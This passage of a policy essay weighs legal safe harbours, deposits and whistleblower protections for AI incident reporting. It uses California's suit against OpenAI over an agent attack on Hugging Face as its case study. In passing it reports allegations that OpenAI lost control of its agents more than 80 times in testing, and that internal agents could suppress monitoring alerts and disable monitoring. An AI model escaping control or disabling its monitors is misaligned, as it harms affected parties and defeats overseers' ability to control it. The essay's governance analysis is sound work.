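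The results would still be uncertain with only about five large developers, because a new model or a change of management could also change the rate. Developers would also need a promise that reports filed during the pilot would stay protected after it ended.

The main objection to legal protection is that a company should not gain immunity by reporting its own failures. A developer could skimp on safeguards, report every break-in on time and leave others to pay for the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for developers' other obligations.

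Companies can also exploit a badly drafted exemption. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research that found consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

The objection is much weaker for near misses, which leave nobody to compensate. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment.

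A refundable deposit could reward reporting without changing liability. IAPS suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A $20 million deposit would give a developer a reason to keep reporting, and the accounting firm could still sue for its full loss.

The White House may favour a broader approach. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software vendor Emergent, the Super Intelligence Force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This account is unconfirmed. Leniency from federal agencies would not by itself prevent a state or an affected party from suing.

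### California's suit against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and later obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

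IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, that they have not been separately confirmed as cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

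The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. For eighty violations each, the two named defendants would owe $200,000 apiece. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. A developer deciding what to disclose cannot know how a court will count violations.

According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had not stonewalled, had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

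California's suit against OpenAI gives developers a reason to want a safe harbour, because the state is using OpenAI's disclosures against it. For example, Attorney General Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In an earlier letter, a coalition of attorneys general likewise relied on "facts already in the public record" to argue that OpenAI may have broken the law (City & State PA, 2026).

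Two months before the suit, OpenAI promised in a published disclosure framework to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Lawyers at other developers might now advise against such a promise. It is not known whether any developer has disclosed less since the suit.

But immunity from such suits could also keep information hidden. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure of 80, which emerged during the state's investigation, is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened.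 A safe harbour that blocked the suit would also have blocked discovery.

Fear of being sued may also explain why OpenAI had not published more, but the case can't show whether it does, because OpenAI never had the option of reporting under legal protection. OpenAI was also under some pressure to make the first disclosure, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might have traced it to OpenAI.

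A safe harbour limited to SB 53's penalties would not have stopped the suit, which rests on general consumer protection and nuisance law. It could affect cases like this one only if it also covered public penalties under other laws. Even then, a state's safe harbour could not bind federal authorities or other states.

### Conditions for a limited safe harbour

A limited safe harbour could halve the public fines for a first-tier incident if the developer met all six conditions below. Courts could still order the developer to change its practices. The narrow bar on use in court would apply to near misses reported in second-tier batches.

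The last column applies the draft to the Hugging Face attack, treating OpenAI's announcement as its initial report.

| Condition | Test | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A report within 72 hours of facts supporting a reasonable belief | Probably met if the clock started on 20 July; doubtful if the irregular activity in May counts |
| Complete | All important facts that staff knew, with later corrections on time | Disputed |
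| Evidence preserved | Logs and models kept from the first specific suspicion | Doubtful; OpenAI copied the message board but deactivated the unreleased model |
| Repairs made | The intermediary confirms by an agreed date that they work | OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards; whether they work is unconfirmed |
| No intent or gross negligence | Nobody caused the incident deliberately or ignored an obvious, serious danger | The state alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger; no court has decided |
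| No effect on compensation | Affected parties can sue and use the report as evidence | Hugging Face could still claim its losses |

The condition on evidence matters because companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records. A developer that deleted its logs should lose the reduction even if its report was accurate.

Gross negligence is the hardest condition to judge, but it should become easier as reports accumulate because, as Hoefer points out, a shared record would help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. The first developer whose agents escape through an unknown flaw may have had no warning, but one that has the same escape a year later, after receiving a notice about the flaw, has much less excuse.

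A developer also needs to know early whether it qualifies for protection, or the promise of it will not influence its decision to report. The intermediary could certify within 30 days that the initial report was prompt and complete on the evidence so far, and that the developer had preserved its records. The authority could challenge the certificate only if new evidence contradicted it. Findings on repairs and negligence would have to come later.

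The protection should not cover advertising or other public statements about safety. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its systems' safety by concealing known weaknesses. Reporting a weakness confidentially to an intermediary should not excuse a company that tells customers the weakness does not exist.

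The draft would only modestly affect a developer's decision to report, because public fines may be a small part of what reporting costs. Suppose reporting costs a developer $50 million, including $5 million in public fines, and concealment adds another $30 million fine if discovered. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 62.5%. Halving the public fines only for developers that report lowers that threshold to about 59%. Full immunity from lawsuits might do more, but the affected parties could no longer sue to recover their losses.

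### Protecting employees

Employees need protection from their employer, which a safe harbour for the company does not provide. NPR reports that California, in its suit, accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested this allegation either.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, or from silencing them through contracts. These employees are protected when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must reasonably believe that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's frontier AI rules.

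Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

These rules leave gaps. Suppose an engineer who trained OpenAI's agents had noticed the irregular activity in May. Safety might not have been part of the engineer's job, and the activity might not have suggested a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. California's general whistleblower law could still protect a report to a government agency, but mainly if the engineer reasonably believed that somebody had broken the law.

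The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, contains no employee protections. An engineer could use its reporting channel, which would accept submissions from the public, but the bill would not stop the employer from dismissing the engineer for doing so. The discussion draft on which the bill was based would have protected workers across the AI industry and prevented them from signing those rights away. It is unconfirmed whether Representative Trahan's rewrite will restore these clauses.

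The bill could also make existing protection uncertain. If it displaced SB 53's reporting rules, California's employee protections might remain in force because they cover a separate subject, but a court would probably have to decide.

An intermediary could give employees a route that does not begin with a lawsuit or a call to a prosecutor. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it. Some engineers would accept that invitation, while others might want a safeguard repaired without helping to sue their employer. The intermediary could handle their reports as follows:

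1. The employee files through an encrypted website and receives a code instead of giving a name. The code lets the employee return to answer questions.
2. A small team removes details that could identify the employee before other analysts see the report.
3. The intermediary requests more records than it needs. If only four people saw a particular alert, it asks for every alert from that quarter.
4. It makes the request in the same form as a random audit and never confirms that anyone sent a tip.
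5. It keeps a dated receipt, which the employee can use to prove that the report came before a dismissal or demotion.

Some employees may still be afraid to report. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people still fear being identified in anonymous systems. They also note that some aviation reporting programmes work with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The intermediary could pay for an independent lawyer to advise employees before they file.

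The law would have to name the intermediary as a protected recipient of reports, because SB 53's list of recipients does not include an independent body. The law should cover contractors and all staff, and protect an employee whose honest, reasonable suspicion turns out to be wrong. It should not protect anyone who deliberately caused the incident or published a working attack. An employer could still discipline an engineer for a careless mistake, but not for reporting it.
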